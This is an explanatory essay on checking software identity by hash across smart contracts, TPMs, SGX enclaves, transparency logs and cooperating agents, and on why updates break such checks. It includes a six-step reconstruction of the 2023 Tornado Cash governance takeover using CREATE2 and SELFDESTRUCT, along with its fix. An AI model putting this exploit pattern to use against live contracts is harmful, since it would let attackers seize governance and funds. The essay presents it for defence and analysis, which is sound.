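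Players may not need to compare code for a choice as simple as whether to pay into a pot. In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's scheme, each player deposits money and commits to a rule that depends only on what the other does. The joint-pot game has four such rules: always pay, never pay, do the same as the other, or do the opposite. A coordinating contract then looks for a pair of actions that fits both rules and carries it out.

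If Alice and Bob both choose "do the same", their rules allow either both or neither to pay. Both players prefer that both pay, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a pair of rules by the outcome they prefer. If Bob switches to "never pay", neither pays, so he gains nothing. Alice is safe whatever Bob chooses, because her money never goes into the pot without his. An extra space in either player's code doesn't change these results.

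Both players have to trust the coordinating contract, but that is one program they can read in advance. The more serious limit is that this works only for actions the ledger can carry out itself. The ledger can move money, but it can't make an agent do something on a computer elsewhere.

### Proxies

A contract can also use the DELEGATECALL instruction to run code stored at another address on the ledger, and that code then acts on the calling contract's own data and money. A proxy is a contract that does little except pass each call on in this way to other code, called the implementation. If the proxy keeps the implementation's address in its stored data, whoever controls that entry can replace the implementation. This can completely change how the proxy behaves, even though its own code and hash stay the same.

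Suppose Alice and Bob put their joint-pot programs behind two identical proxies. When Alice's program looks up the code hash at "this contract's address", it gets the hash of her proxy. That matches the hash of Bob's proxy, so Alice pays. But Bob has pointed his proxy to a program that always returns his money.

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) found that 14.2 per cent of the roughly 50 million contracts on Ethereum in September 2022 were proxies. Many of them can't change their implementation. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3 per cent of a set of 44 million contracts were upgradeable proxies. Actual upgrades seem to be rarer still. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024), by Liu, Li and colleagues, found that developers had upgraded 583 of 57,118 proxies with published source code,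 about 1 per cent. These low rates offer some reassurance about ordinary contracts, but not about an opponent who chooses a proxy in order to cheat.

The DELEGATECALL instruction is visible in a proxy's code, so whoever draws up a list of permitted hashes can leave out programs that contain it, or require a separate check of the implementation. The same caution applies to contracts that aren't proxies but call other programs. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) gives the example of a contract whose behaviour depends on an address that the user supplies.

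### Accounts that borrow code

Until 2025, Ethereum accounts controlled by a private key had no code. Buterin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7702*, proposed letting these accounts borrow code through "delegation", for example to combine several payments into one transaction. The feature went live with Ethereum's Pectra upgrade on 7 May 2025, according to the software company Chainstack. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) reports 2 to 3 million delegations a day by the end of that year on major blockchains that run Ethereum-style programs.

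The account's owner signs an authorisation that names a contract. The nodes then store in the account a 23-byte pointer made up of three fixed bytes and the contract's address. When someone calls the account, the nodes follow the pointer and run the contract's code with the account's own money and data.

EXTCODEHASH returns the hash of the 23 bytes themselves, not of the contract they point to. In an earlier draft of *EIP-7702*, it followed the pointer and returned the contract's hash, and a reader in the online discussion asked whether anyone had analysed how this would affect existing contracts that rely on code hashes. Buterin and colleagues explain that under that rule an account could "temporarily masquerade as having a particular codehash". Bob could have pointed his account to the joint-pot contract, passed Alice's check, and then pointed it somewhere else.

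With the final design, a genuine joint-pot contract never matches a delegated account. But if Alice and Bob both delegate their accounts to that contract, their pointers are identical, so the hashes match. This match is much weaker than one between contracts. It shows which code would run if someone called Bob's account now, but Bob still has his private key, so he can change or remove the pointer, or spend the money in an ordinary transaction.

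### The Tornado Cash takeover

In May 2023, an attacker took control of Tornado Cash's voting system because voters had approved an address and the code at that address then changed. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency to make payments harder to trace. Holders of its token, TORN, lock their tokens in a governance contract to vote on changes. Each proposal is itself a contract, and voters approve its address. If the vote passes, anyone can make the governance contract run the code at that address through DELEGATECALL, which lets the code alter the governance contract's records.

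The attacker submitted a proposal that was supposedly the same as one voters had already accepted, but it contained an extra function that could destroy the proposal contract. To put different code at the same address, the attacker used two instructions for creating contracts. With CREATE, the new address depends on the creator's address and a counter of how many contracts it has created, but not on the new contract's code. With CREATE2, the address depends on the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the new contract's set-up code.

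Composable Security, a Polish firm that audits smart contracts, reconstructed the attack. In outline, it went like this:

1. The attacker's first contract used CREATE2 to create a second contract, the deployer, at a predictable address.
2. The deployer used CREATE to put the harmless-looking proposal on the ledger.
3. Voters approved the proposal's address.
4. The attacker destroyed both the proposal and the deployer, using the instruction SELFDESTRUCT.
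5. The first contract recreated the deployer from the same set-up code and number, so it had the same address as before. Its counter started again from the beginning.
6. The deployer used CREATE to deploy malicious code. Its address and counter were the same as in step 2, so the new code took the approved proposal's address.

When the governance contract ran the proposal, the malicious code credited 10,000 locked TORN to each of many accounts the attacker had prepared, giving them 1.2 million votes in total. There were only about 70,000 legitimate votes, according to Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, so the attacker could now pass any proposal.

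A participant in the online thread *Potential security implications of CREATE2?* foresaw this kind of attack, warning that Ethereum's users depended on a principle of "audit once, trust many", which would no longer work. The thread also includes a suggestion to check the target's code during each call and abandon the call if it doesn't match.

Published figures for the loss range from about $680,000 to more than $2 million, mostly because they measure different things. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported that the attacker took 483,000 TORN and sold 379,000 of them for $680,000 of ether, or about $1.79 each. The security company OpenZeppelin (2023) estimated the loss at about $750,000, which is close to those proceeds. Behnke's figure of $2,173,500 values all 483,000 tokens at $4.50, close to the market price after the attack.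 The Block reported that TORN fell from a high of $7.30 the day before to as low as $3.75, then recovered to $4.60. At $7.30, the 483,000 tokens would have been worth about $3.5 million.

OpenZeppelin also lists $275 million as "at risk", which doesn't mean it was lost. The Block cites a security researcher who found that the attacker couldn't take the cryptocurrency users had deposited for mixing, except from one pool on another blockchain. That pool's code was upgradeable, so whoever controlled the votes could change it. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker later proposed handing back the voting system, and that the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against.

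### Would a hash check have stopped it?

A hash check would have stopped this attack. The pseudonymous developer AlienTornadosaurusHex wrote a fix in which the governance contract records a proposal's EXTCODEHASH when someone submits it and looks up the hash again just before running the proposal. If the two hashes differ, the contract skips the proposal and marks it as finished. They would have differed in the takeover because the attacker replaced the harmless-looking code with malicious code after submitting the proposal. The attacker couldn't have swapped the code between the second lookup and execution, since both happen in the same transaction.

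A reviewer of the draft suggested in *Quick Review* that the call should fail when the hashes differ, because a proposal that never runs successfully expires anyway. *Governance upgrade to patch exploit*, the proposal that combined the repair with several other fixes, lists this protection first. The governance contract was itself a proxy, so the repair replaced the implementation behind it. Anyone watching the hash at the governance contract's own address would have seen no change after such an upgrade.

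The repair guarantees only that the code that runs is the code people voted on, so voters still have to read it. The attacker's original proposal contained a self-destruct function that voters overlooked, and they could equally overlook one that stole tokens directly. A proposal could also pass the check and then call an upgradeable contract whose implementation had changed since the vote.

In 2024, Ethereum closed the route that the attacker had used. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780* limits SELFDESTRUCT so that it deletes a contract's code only in the transaction that created the contract. After that, it only sends the contract's money elsewhere. The Tornado Cash proposal had to stay on the ledger while people voted, so under this rule its author couldn't have deleted and replaced it. The stated reason for the change is a planned new way of storing the ledger that would make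 deleting a whole account impractical, and the change wasn't a response to the takeover.

Some developers had been using deletion and redeployment for legitimate upgrades, and a participant in the discussion of *EIP-6780* objected that the change could freeze assets in their contracts. The proposal directs these developers to proxies instead. A verifier could notice a redeployment because it gave the contract a new code hash, but upgrading a proxy leaves the hash unchanged.

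For an ordinary contract deployed in an earlier transaction, the address now fixes the code about as firmly as the hash does. The hash is still useful when the parties are strangers, because approving an address covers only the contract at that address. If Alice approves a hash instead, her contract can recognise a copy that Bob deployed a minute ago at an address she has never seen.

*EIP-7761* (Maiboroda, Dobaczewski and Ferrin, 2024) describes a planned new format for Ethereum programs that would have prevented contracts in that format from inspecting other contracts' code. It proposed a narrow exception: an instruction that would report only whether an address had code and in which format. A contract could not have used this instruction to check whether another contract's code was the same as its own. The proposal has since stalled.

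## Why does an update break the match?

A verifier that has only a program's original hash can't tell a security patch from an attack, so it rejects both. Until someone updates its list of accepted hashes, it also keeps accepting the original version, which still has the security hole.

Lists go out of date quickly because software needs frequent repairs. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (2022), a proposal for starting Linux computers more securely, assumes that all the software involved regularly contains vulnerabilities, and that vendors must keep updating it and revoking the old versions.

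### 59,049 acceptable values

Suppose a PC measures ten components into one register, always in the same order, vendors support three versions of each, and any combination of versions can run. The register then has 3^10 = 59,049 valid final values. When one vendor releases a fourth version of its component, it adds 3^9 = 19,683 more.

With the event log, a remote verifier needs only the thirty individual hashes. But before releasing a sealed secret, the TPM checks only the register's final value, not the log, so an update to any of the ten components can prevent the secret from being released.

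However, a computer that is about to install an update needs only one of the 59,049 values, the one that the register will hold after the next restart. If the updater can calculate that value, it can seal the secret to it in advance.

According to *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, this was hard to do on most Linux systems in 2022. The widely used boot loader GRUB measures the path it takes through its instructions as well as the files it loads, which makes the result very hard to predict. Each computer also typically builds its own initrd, the small set of files that the kernel uses to find and unlock the main disk, so the initrd's hash differs between machines. And if many applications had each sealed their own secrets, no mechanism existed to reseal them all before an update and remove the old copies afterwards.

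### BitLocker in April 2026

BitLocker is the disk encryption built into Windows. On a typical PC, the TPM releases the disk's key at start-up only if certain PCRs hold the expected values. If they don't, Windows shows a recovery screen where the user must enter a 48-digit recovery key.

PCR 7 suits this purpose because it stays the same when Microsoft releases a new Boot Manager, the Windows boot loader, signed with the same certificate.

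In 2026 the certificate had to change. The Secure Boot certificates on most Windows computers began to expire in June, and in the months before that Microsoft was installing newer ones and moving computers to a Boot Manager signed with a certificate from 2023. On 14 April it released update KB5083769 for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, and some computers asked for the recovery key at the next restart. According to Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769*, this happened only if all of the following were true:

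1. BitLocker was on for the drive that holds Windows.
2. An administrator had chosen the PCRs for BitLocker by hand and included PCR 7.
3. Windows reported that binding to PCR 7 was "Not Possible" on that computer.
4. The computer's firmware already accepted the 2023 certificate.
5. The computer was not yet running the Boot Manager signed with it.

So the administrator's setting relied on a register that Windows classed as unusable for this purpose. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5082063*, the notes for Windows Server 2025, identify the automatic switch to the 2023 Boot Manager as the trigger but don't explain how it led to the recovery screen. Probably the firmware recorded the new certificate in PCR 7, so the register no longer held the value to which BitLocker had sealed the disk's key, and the TPM kept that key locked. Users had to enter the recovery key only once, presumably because Windows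 then sealed the disk's key to the new value.

Microsoft had replaced one of its own certificates with another. Although nobody had attacked these computers, the TPM responded as it would have to a boot loader from an unknown source.

Windows Report's *Windows 11 KB5083769 & KB5082052 Incorrectly Trigger BitLocker Recovery Prompts* (2026) noted that the problem also occurred on Windows 11 version 23H2, Windows 10, and Windows Server 2022 and 2025. Microsoft described the number of affected systems as limited and thought the combination of conditions was unlikely on personal computers not managed by an IT department. Windows Latest (2026) doubted this because of complaints on Microsoft's forums. Neither gave a count, and some of the complaints may have had other causes.

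Microsoft released the fixes over five months:

| Windows version | Update with the fix | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11, 24H2 and 25H2 | KB5089549 | May 2026 |
| Windows 11, 23H2 | KB5093998 | June 2026 |
| Windows Server 2025 | KB5094125 | June 2026 |
| Windows 10 | KB5122878 | September 2026 |

The dates for version 23H2 and the server come from Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5082052* and *June 9, 2026—KB5094125*. Windows 10 was fixed last. A correction dated 17 August in Microsoft's *June 9, 2026—KB5094127* withdraws a July entry and says the problem was still unresolved. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration* (2026) then names KB5122878 as the fix, and Pureinfotech's *KB5122878 (build 19045.7725) for Windows 10 ESU drops as the September 2026* (2026) dates that update to September.

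According to Microsoft, a computer with the problematic setting can't install the 2023 Boot Manager after the May update, and Windows logs an event recording this. The measurement still matches because the boot code hasn't changed. Microsoft strongly recommends removing the setting so the computer can install the new Boot Manager and keep receiving the latest Secure Boot protection. Windows Latest reported that the update had dealt with the root cause, which goes further than Microsoft's account.

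An administrator can remove the setting, then suspend BitLocker and resume it, which binds the key to the registers that Windows chooses by default. An administrator who wants to keep the setting can suspend BitLocker, install the new Boot Manager, restart and turn protection back on. While BitLocker is suspended, the disk's key is stored on it unprotected, so anyone who took the computer then could read its files.

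Microsoft also briefly offered a rollback that prevented the switch to the new Boot Manager. Windows Report found that this option had disappeared by 22 April, without explanation.

### Earlier recovery screens

A recovery screen after an update doesn't prove that a changed measurement caused it. Windows users had seen these screens in at least three earlier episodes, but only the July 2024 episode clearly involved the measurements.

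Microsoft's *July 9, 2024—KB5040442* announced that BitLocker's default profile would include PCR 4 in addition to PCRs 7 and 11. PCR 4 covers the boot code, so this made the check stricter. According to BornCity's *Windows Bitlocker recovery key query bug fixed by August 2024 updates*, the change was meant to close CVE-2024-38058, a vulnerability that let attackers bypass BitLocker. Some devices then showed recovery screens, which Microsoft attributed in August to incompatible firmware. Microsoft disabled the fix and the prompts stopped, but customers who wanted protection from the vulnerability now had to apply other measures by hand.

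The recovery screens of May 2025 had a different cause. Update KB5058379 could crash LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, on certain Windows 10 computers with Intel processors. The crash started Automatic Repair, which needed the recovery key to continue, according to Neowin's report on Microsoft's notice.

The cause of the October 2025 problem is unknown. heise online's *Windows* quoted a notice that Microsoft had shown only to paying administrators. According to the notice, the problem mainly affected Intel computers that can stay connected to the network in a low-power mode, and users had to enter the key once. One would expect a single prompt if a measurement had changed and Windows had then adjusted to it, but Microsoft was still investigating and gave no cause.

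These episodes were mostly a nuisance because a recovery key unlocks the drive whatever the PCRs contain. However, heise online warned that Windows often turns BitLocker on for home users who have never saved a copy of their key and so risk losing their data.

### Data sealed to one enclave

An enclave has no recovery key unless its developer builds one. With Intel's SGX, an enclave that wants to store data on disk asks the processor for a sealing key. The processor computes the key from a secret inside the chip and, if the enclave asks for an exact match, from the enclave's measurement:

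```
K1 = derive(chip secret, MRENCLAVE of version 1)
K2 = derive(chip secret, MRENCLAVE of version 2)
```

Nobody has to store K1, because version 1 can request it again whenever it runs on the same processor. But version 2 has a different MRENCLAVE, so it receives K2, which can't decrypt anything version 1 saved. If nobody has planned for this when version 2 replaces version 1, the data stays on the disk but the new program can't read it.

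The operator can sometimes recover the data by starting version 1 again and having it send the data to version 2. Version 1 first has to check that the recipient is version 2. It can't contain version 2's hash, because version 2 didn't exist when the developer compiled version 1. If it accepted any hash the operator supplied, a dishonest operator could supply the hash of a program that leaks the data. The developer therefore has to decide, before releasing version 1, how it will recognise its successors. If version 1 has no way to export its data, no later patch can add one, because the patched program would have a different hash and so receive a different key.

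The rescue also requires the original processor. If that chip fails, no version of the program can compute K1 again.

Suppose version 2 fixes a hole that lets an attacker extract data from version 1. Installing it doesn't protect the data already on the disk, which is sealed to the exact hash of version 1. Version 2 can be locked out of that data, while an attacker who controls the computer can load version 1 again, let it fetch K1 from the processor and exploit the hole. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* describes the same problem with TPMs, where an attacker who can exploit an old version of the operating system can still get the secrets created under it, even after the owner has installed a newer one.

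A developer could keep a backup key outside the enclave, like BitLocker's recovery key. But whoever holds that key can read the data without running the enclave, and users may have chosen an enclave to prevent exactly that. SGX can also tie the sealing key to the developer's signature instead of MRENCLAVE, but that means trusting everything the developer signs.

### Two agents and one patch

When two programs check each other, an update on one side is enough to separate them. Let agents A and B both run version 1 of a CliqueBot, with hash h1, and let each accept only a partner whose hash equals its own. A installs a patch and now has hash h2:

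| | A's hash | B's hash | Does A accept B? | Does B accept A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the patch** | h1 | h1 | Yes | Yes |
| **A has patched** | h2 | h1 | No | No |
| **Both have patched** | h2 | h2 | Yes | Yes |

If A and B play one round of the prisoner's dilemma a day, with the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3 points a day while the hashes match and 1 point while they don't. If B patches a week after A, each ends up with 14 fewer points, although neither intended to defect.

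The effect is larger in a group. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs. When half of the agents have installed the patch, 2,500 of those pairs combine an old version with a new one, so the agents in slightly more than half of all pairs refuse each other.

This gives each agent a reason to wait. Suppose the hole in version 1 costs whoever runs it 1 point a day on average. The daily results are then:

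| | B keeps version 1 | B installs version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps version 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A installs version 2** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both do best if both patch. But if A expects B to keep version 1, A gets 2 points by keeping it too and only 1 by patching alone. B reasons the same way, so both may keep running a program they know is faulty. Patching is worthwhile regardless of what the other does only when the hole loses a party more than 2 points a day. Exact matching therefore most discourages repairs of small and moderate holes.

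The obvious fix is for each agent to accept both h1 and h2 for a while, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose version 2 accepts both hashes, version 1 accepts only h1, and A patches first. A recognises B's hash and cooperates, but B doesn't recognise A's hash and defects. A gets 0 and B gets 5, which is worse for A than mutual refusal. If the agents complete a two-way handshake before either commits, B's refusal ends the exchange and A loses only the chance to cooperate. Without that handshake, B has to accept h2 before A installs the patch.

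That requires someone to know h2 in advance. The developer can publish it only after finishing version 2, and in an emergency the patch may need to be installed almost immediately after that. B also needs a reason to trust h2. If B reads version 2 first, B can compare it with version 1 and find the hole it fixes, and so can anyone else who obtains a copy while A is still vulnerable.

The list of accepted hashes also has to be stored somewhere. If it is part of the measured code, adding h2 to version 1 changes version 1's hash, so preparing for the update already breaks the match. If the list is in a separate file that the machine doesn't measure, the agents can change it without changing their hashes, but a matching hash then no longer shows whom the other agent will accept. B could run the expected program with a list that leaves A out, and defect while A cooperates.

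Suppose A and B have solved these problems. The patch is ready on day 0, A can install it on day 1, and B needs until day 8 to test it. They have three options:

| Plan | Days without cooperation | Days A runs the faulty version | Days B runs the faulty version | What they must arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each patches when ready and accepts only its own hash** | 7 | 1 | 8 | Nothing |
| **Both wait until day 8** | 0 | 8 | 8 | A common date |
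| **Both accept h1 and h2, and each patches when ready** | 0 | 1 | 8 | h2 on both lists before day 1, and a date for removing h1 |

Accepting both hashes, the option that looks best in the table, leaves A dealing for a week with a partner known to be vulnerable. An attacker who takes over B that week can send messages to A from a program whose start-up measurement is still on A's list. A third party could also start its own copy of version 1, which would pass A's check just as B's copy does.

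A can end this exposure at any time by removing h1 from its list, but doing so before day 8 cuts off B. With a hundred agents, they must either all keep h1 on their lists until the slowest has patched or refuse to deal with those that haven't.

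## What can stand in for an exact hash?

Updates cause trouble because each hash on the verifier's list matches only one exact file. A verifier can avoid this by checking something that stays the same when the file changes, such as the key that signed the program, or by letting someone else update the list. Either way, someone can change the code without asking the verifier, so it matters what the verifier still checks, who can make changes, and how anyone would notice a bad one.

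### The signer's key

An SGX processor records two identities for each enclave: MRENCLAVE, the exact hash, and MRSIGNER, the hash of the developer's public key. Anati, Gueron and colleagues, who described this part of the design for Intel, write that the developer signs a certificate containing the program's expected MRENCLAVE, a product number and a security version number. When the enclave loads, the processor checks the signature and compares the MRENCLAVE it has measured with the one in the certificate. It stores MRSIGNER only if both checks succeed. Programs signed with the same key have the same MRSIGNER, even if their code is different.

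A verifier can then replace its list of hashes with a rule such as "signed by this key, product 7, security version 2 or higher". The rule needs the product number because a developer may sign several unrelated programs with one key. The security version is separate from the ordinary version number, and releases with different features can share the same security version. A developer raises it when a release fixes a security hole, and verifiers can then reject releases with a lower security version.

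The same numbers help with sealed data. If an enclave asks for a sealing key tied to its signer, the processor computes the key from the security version instead of the exact hash:

```
K1 = derive(chip secret, MRSIGNER, product number, 1)
K2 = derive(chip secret, MRSIGNER, product number, 2)
```

An enclave can get the key for its own security version or an earlier one, but not a later one. A program with security version 2 can get K1, decrypt the old data and re-encrypt it with K2. A program with security version 1 can't get K2, so an attacker who reloads the old program can't read what the new one has saved.

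However, the old program can still read anything sealed with K1, so a copy of the disk made before the update is as exposed as data sealed to the old program's exact hash. Anati and colleagues suggest sealing data to the exact MRENCLAVE if nobody should use it after a break-in. Their example is a login credential, which the service can cancel and replace.

Whoever holds the signing key can now change the code without the verifier's approval. The quote still contains MRENCLAVE, so a careful verifier could record every hash it receives and investigate new ones. But a verifier that checks only the signer will also accept a harmful release signed with the same key. The developer could even sign a special version for one victim that nobody else would ever see.

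### Boot code from a trusted vendor

PCR 7 applies the same idea to starting a PC. It records which certificate approved the boot code rather than the code's hash. In 2017, Matthew Garrett, a Linux security developer who blogs as mjg59, argued for using it so that Linux computers could be updated without resealing the disk's key each time. He reasoned that users already have to trust their operating system's vendor, which could put a back door in the system, so they may as well accept anything the vendor signs.

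The argument covers only code that the vendor signs. Most Linux computers built their own initrd, which nobody signed and PCR 7 didn't cover. An attacker could change the initrd to copy the disk's key as soon as the TPM released it. Measuring the initrd into PCR 7 would have brought back the problem with updates. So Garrett proposed a small extra initrd inside the signed kernel image. It would fetch the key, store it in the kernel and then extend PCR 7 so the TPM wouldn't release the key again.

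*Brave New Trusted Boot World*, by the systemd developer Lennart Poettering, objects that the Secure Boot keys in common use cover too much software to do more than block known bad programs. He proposed in 2022 that each operating system should have its own key for signing expected PCR values:

1. The vendor combines the kernel, the initrd and the start-up options in a single file.
2. The vendor calculates what value this file will produce in PCR 11, signs the value and adds the signature to the file. The measurement has to leave out the signature, which doesn't exist until the vendor knows the value.
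3. When a computer encrypts its disk, the TPM seals the disk's key under a rule. It will release the key only if it receives a signature from the vendor's key on the current value of PCR 11.
4. After an update, the new file brings its own signature, so the TPM releases the disk's key without any resealing.

The signature on an old, faulty release stays valid, so Poettering added a counter. A TPM can hold counters that software can increase but never decrease, and each signature would also specify the counter values for which it is valid. In his example, an imaginary distribution finds a serious hole in its release 5.1 and fixes it in 5.3:

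| Release | Valid counter values | Can it unlock the disk when the counter is at 121? |
|---|---|---|
| **5.1** | 100 to 120 | No |
| **5.2** | 100 to 121 | Yes |
| **5.3** | 121 to 122 | Yes |

Release 5.3 must raise the counter to 121 before it can unlock the disk, and 5.1 can never unlock the disk after that. This is stronger than SGX's version numbers, because the old release loses access even to old data. It doesn't protect a computer that hasn't started 5.3 yet. In October 2022 the counter was still a proposal, although systemd already contained most of the rest.

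The vendor can change the code here, and the TPM cannot distinguish a harmful release from a good one. If the vendor uses the key for only one operating system, a mistake or theft affects fewer computers.

### Replacing the key

A signer check also requires an exact match, but on a key. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key, so a new key gives an unrelated MRSIGNER, just as a new program gives an unrelated MRENCLAVE. This is probably why the Windows computers prompted users for recovery keys in April 2026, when Microsoft changed its boot certificate. The advantage of checking the signer is that keys change much less often than code.

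When a key does change, the same problems arise as with an exact hash. Verifiers have to add the new key to their lists before the first program signed with it arrives, and later remove the old one. A program signed with the new key can't read data that an enclave sealed to the old MRSIGNER, so a program signed with the old key has to transfer it.

The old key could sign a statement naming its successor, and verifiers would then accept the new key automatically. This works if the developer is retiring the key on schedule. But a thief who has copied the key can sign such a statement too, and a verifier can't tell the thief's statement from the developer's. If the developer has lost the key, nobody can sign one. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* assumes that vendors can keep their keys reasonably safe in special hardware and seldom need to replace them, so its design offers little help if that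 assumption is wrong.

### Transparency logs

A verifier can also keep checking exact hashes but let someone else maintain the list, as with manufacturers' files of reference values. The verifier must then trust the maintainer, who could send one customer a list with an extra hash. A transparency log makes this much harder, because the list is public and anyone can check that nobody has removed an entry.

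The practice comes from the web, where sites prove their identity with certificates. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a conference talk, traces it to an attack on DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. The first public log of certificates appeared in 2013. Chrome began to require log entries in 2015, and all major browsers now require them.

A log needs a way to prove that it contains an entry without sending the whole list. Its operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, in simplified form:

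```
root = H( H(H(e1) || H(e2)) || H(H(e3) || H(e4)) )
```

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator sends H(e4) and H(H(e1) || H(e2)). The verifier hashes e3, combines the three values in the right order and compares the result with the operator's signed root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer root includes every earlier entry.

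The operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. To catch this, verifiers or independent monitors have to compare the roots they have received. Someone also has to examine the entries, because they can be false even if no one can alter them afterwards. *The Architecture of Accountability* gives the example of a person who publishes a list of every meal they have eaten for their nutritionist to read, and leaves open who could check it.

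### Project Oak and Private Cloud Compute

Google (2023) describes how its research project Oak uses a log for programs that process private data in TEEs. The build system first records how it made the program, including the tools and commands it used. If this record passes automatic checks, the Oak team signs an endorsement of the program with a key that only the team can use. Before sending any data, the user's software checks the endorsement's signature and the proof that the endorsement is in the log. It also checks that the endorsement and the quote name the same program.

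This guarantees that the Oak team can't give anyone a version that it has kept out of the public log. Google says it also guarantees that each user is dealing with the same version as everyone else, but if the log contains two endorsed versions, two users may get different ones. Oak's source code is public too, so outsiders can read it and, if the build is reproducible, confirm that it produces the endorsed program.

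Apple uses a public log of software releases for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, so Apple can still change the code whenever it likes, but the phone won't send data to a server running an unlogged release.

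Apple logs each release's hash first and may publish the software later. It promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders can see that a release exists but can't examine it, and a harmful one could already be processing people's data. Apple publishes the complete programs but only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to study much of the system as machine code.

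They can do this with software described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, which lets them check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Outsiders can find serious flaws in the system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher received $150,000 for a vulnerability. Apple (2026) has also published an accountants' report on its controls over the provisioning system for these servers, covering the year to April 2026. Such a report can reveal poor procedures, but it can't replace reading the code.

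In June 2026 Apple was extending the system to Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware there. Any component that an attacker could use to extract user data must attest through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key leaked from one manufacturer shouldn't be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. Only Apple can approve software, wherever the servers are.

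Some services let users choose how strict the match must be. Tinfoil, a company that runs programs in enclaves, lets customers accept a named project, one revision of it or one exact hash. The exact hash gives customers the most control, but they then have to handle every update.

### Checking what a program does

A signature or a log entry identifies a program, but the verifier usually wants to know how the program behaves. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed checking that directly by running the program on a trusted virtual machine. Here the term means software that executes portable code, such as Java's runtime, not a simulated computer. The runtime can analyse the program beforehand and monitor it as it runs, then report the results to the verifier.

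Haldar and colleagues tested the idea on a file-sharing network similar to Gnutella, where computers normally accept each other's messages without checking them. An attacker can overload a victim's computer by announcing that the victim has a popular file. The researchers changed Java's networking code so that a small "protocol watcher", supplied by the remote server, could inspect every outgoing message. The watcher checked that a computer announcing itself gave its own address, and that a computer offering a file had it. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher, so any slowdown was too small to measure.

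The computer's owner can install any version of any file-sharing program, and the watcher will report it only if it breaks one of these two rules. The verifier still needs an exact match for the virtual machine, its standard libraries and all the software beneath them, since an altered library could disable the checks. In the prototype, the operating system attested to all this, because Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware at the time.

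No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically. A watcher also avoids this problem, because it needs to judge only the messages a program actually sends. In the prisoner's dilemma, a watcher could block every "defect" message to a partner that has the same watcher. Any two programs with that watcher would then be safe from each other's defection, as two copies of CliqueBot are, as long as they could make their moves only through messages the watcher sees. Only the watchers would have to match exactly, and they might need fewer updates than the agents.

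The difficulty is writing the rules. It is easy to check whether a computer has the file it offers, but much harder to define misuse of confidential data. Haldar and colleagues noted that few existing analyses checked what a remote server would need to verify, because most were designed to protect a computer from the programs running on it.

### Certified properties

Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (also from 2004), leave the judgement to a trusted third party. This certifier examines a configuration S, meaning a particular set of software and hardware, and signs a certificate that S has some property P. P might be that the system keeps its programs strictly separate from one another. The computer then has to prove two things to the verifier:

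- Its TPM has measured some configuration S.
- The certifier has signed a certificate linking that same S to the property P that the verifier requires.

A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, lets the verifier confirm that the computer has property P without learning what S is. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) turned the proposal into a concrete protocol.

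Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to hide S because they feared that powerful companies would use attestation against competitors. A film seller that can see every customer's exact software can refuse to serve anyone who uses Linux. Hiding S also makes it harder for attackers to find vulnerable machines. Updates become simpler too, because the computer can reseal its data to a new configuration if that configuration has a certificate for the same property as the old one.

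The certifier now decides which changes are acceptable, and its mistakes are hard to notice because the verifier never sees S. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted misconduct by the certifier to be detectable. In one version of their scheme, the certifier publishes a list of all the configurations that have a given property, which outsiders could examine. But they also wanted to stop verifiers from rejecting particular configurations, and they concluded that preventing this completely would require the certifier to keep the list secret. If deception is the main concern, the public list is probably better for the verifier.

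Neither of the two 2004 proposals seems to have spread much beyond research. The main reason is probably that, as Sadeghi and Stüble themselves wrote, it is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice to determine which properties a configuration has. They added that even the companies that sold films and music couldn't state their own requirements formally. The certifier would also have to examine every update quickly enough that users weren't left with a faulty version. If a new bug showed that a certificate was wrong, the certifier would have to withdraw it and make sure every verifier found out. Sadeghi and Stüble considered using short-lived certificates but called this solution unsatisfying.

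Project Oak now does something similar on a smaller scale. According to a talk summary from Transparency.dev, its endorsements contain claims about a program's properties and are valid for a limited time. The developer signs each endorsement and records the signature in a public log. The claims are supposed to be falsifiable, meaning there should be a clear procedure for disproving them. The developer vouches for its own work without an independent certifier, but an outsider who finds a false claim can point to a permanent record of it.

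### Votes and waiting periods

A smart contract can also hold the list of accepted hashes. Other contracts, or enclaves that read the ledger, then accept any program on the list, and the contract's code determines how the list can change. The code might require a majority vote of token holders, a waiting period, or both before the contract adds a new hash. Ethereum developers call a contract that enforces such a wait a timelock.

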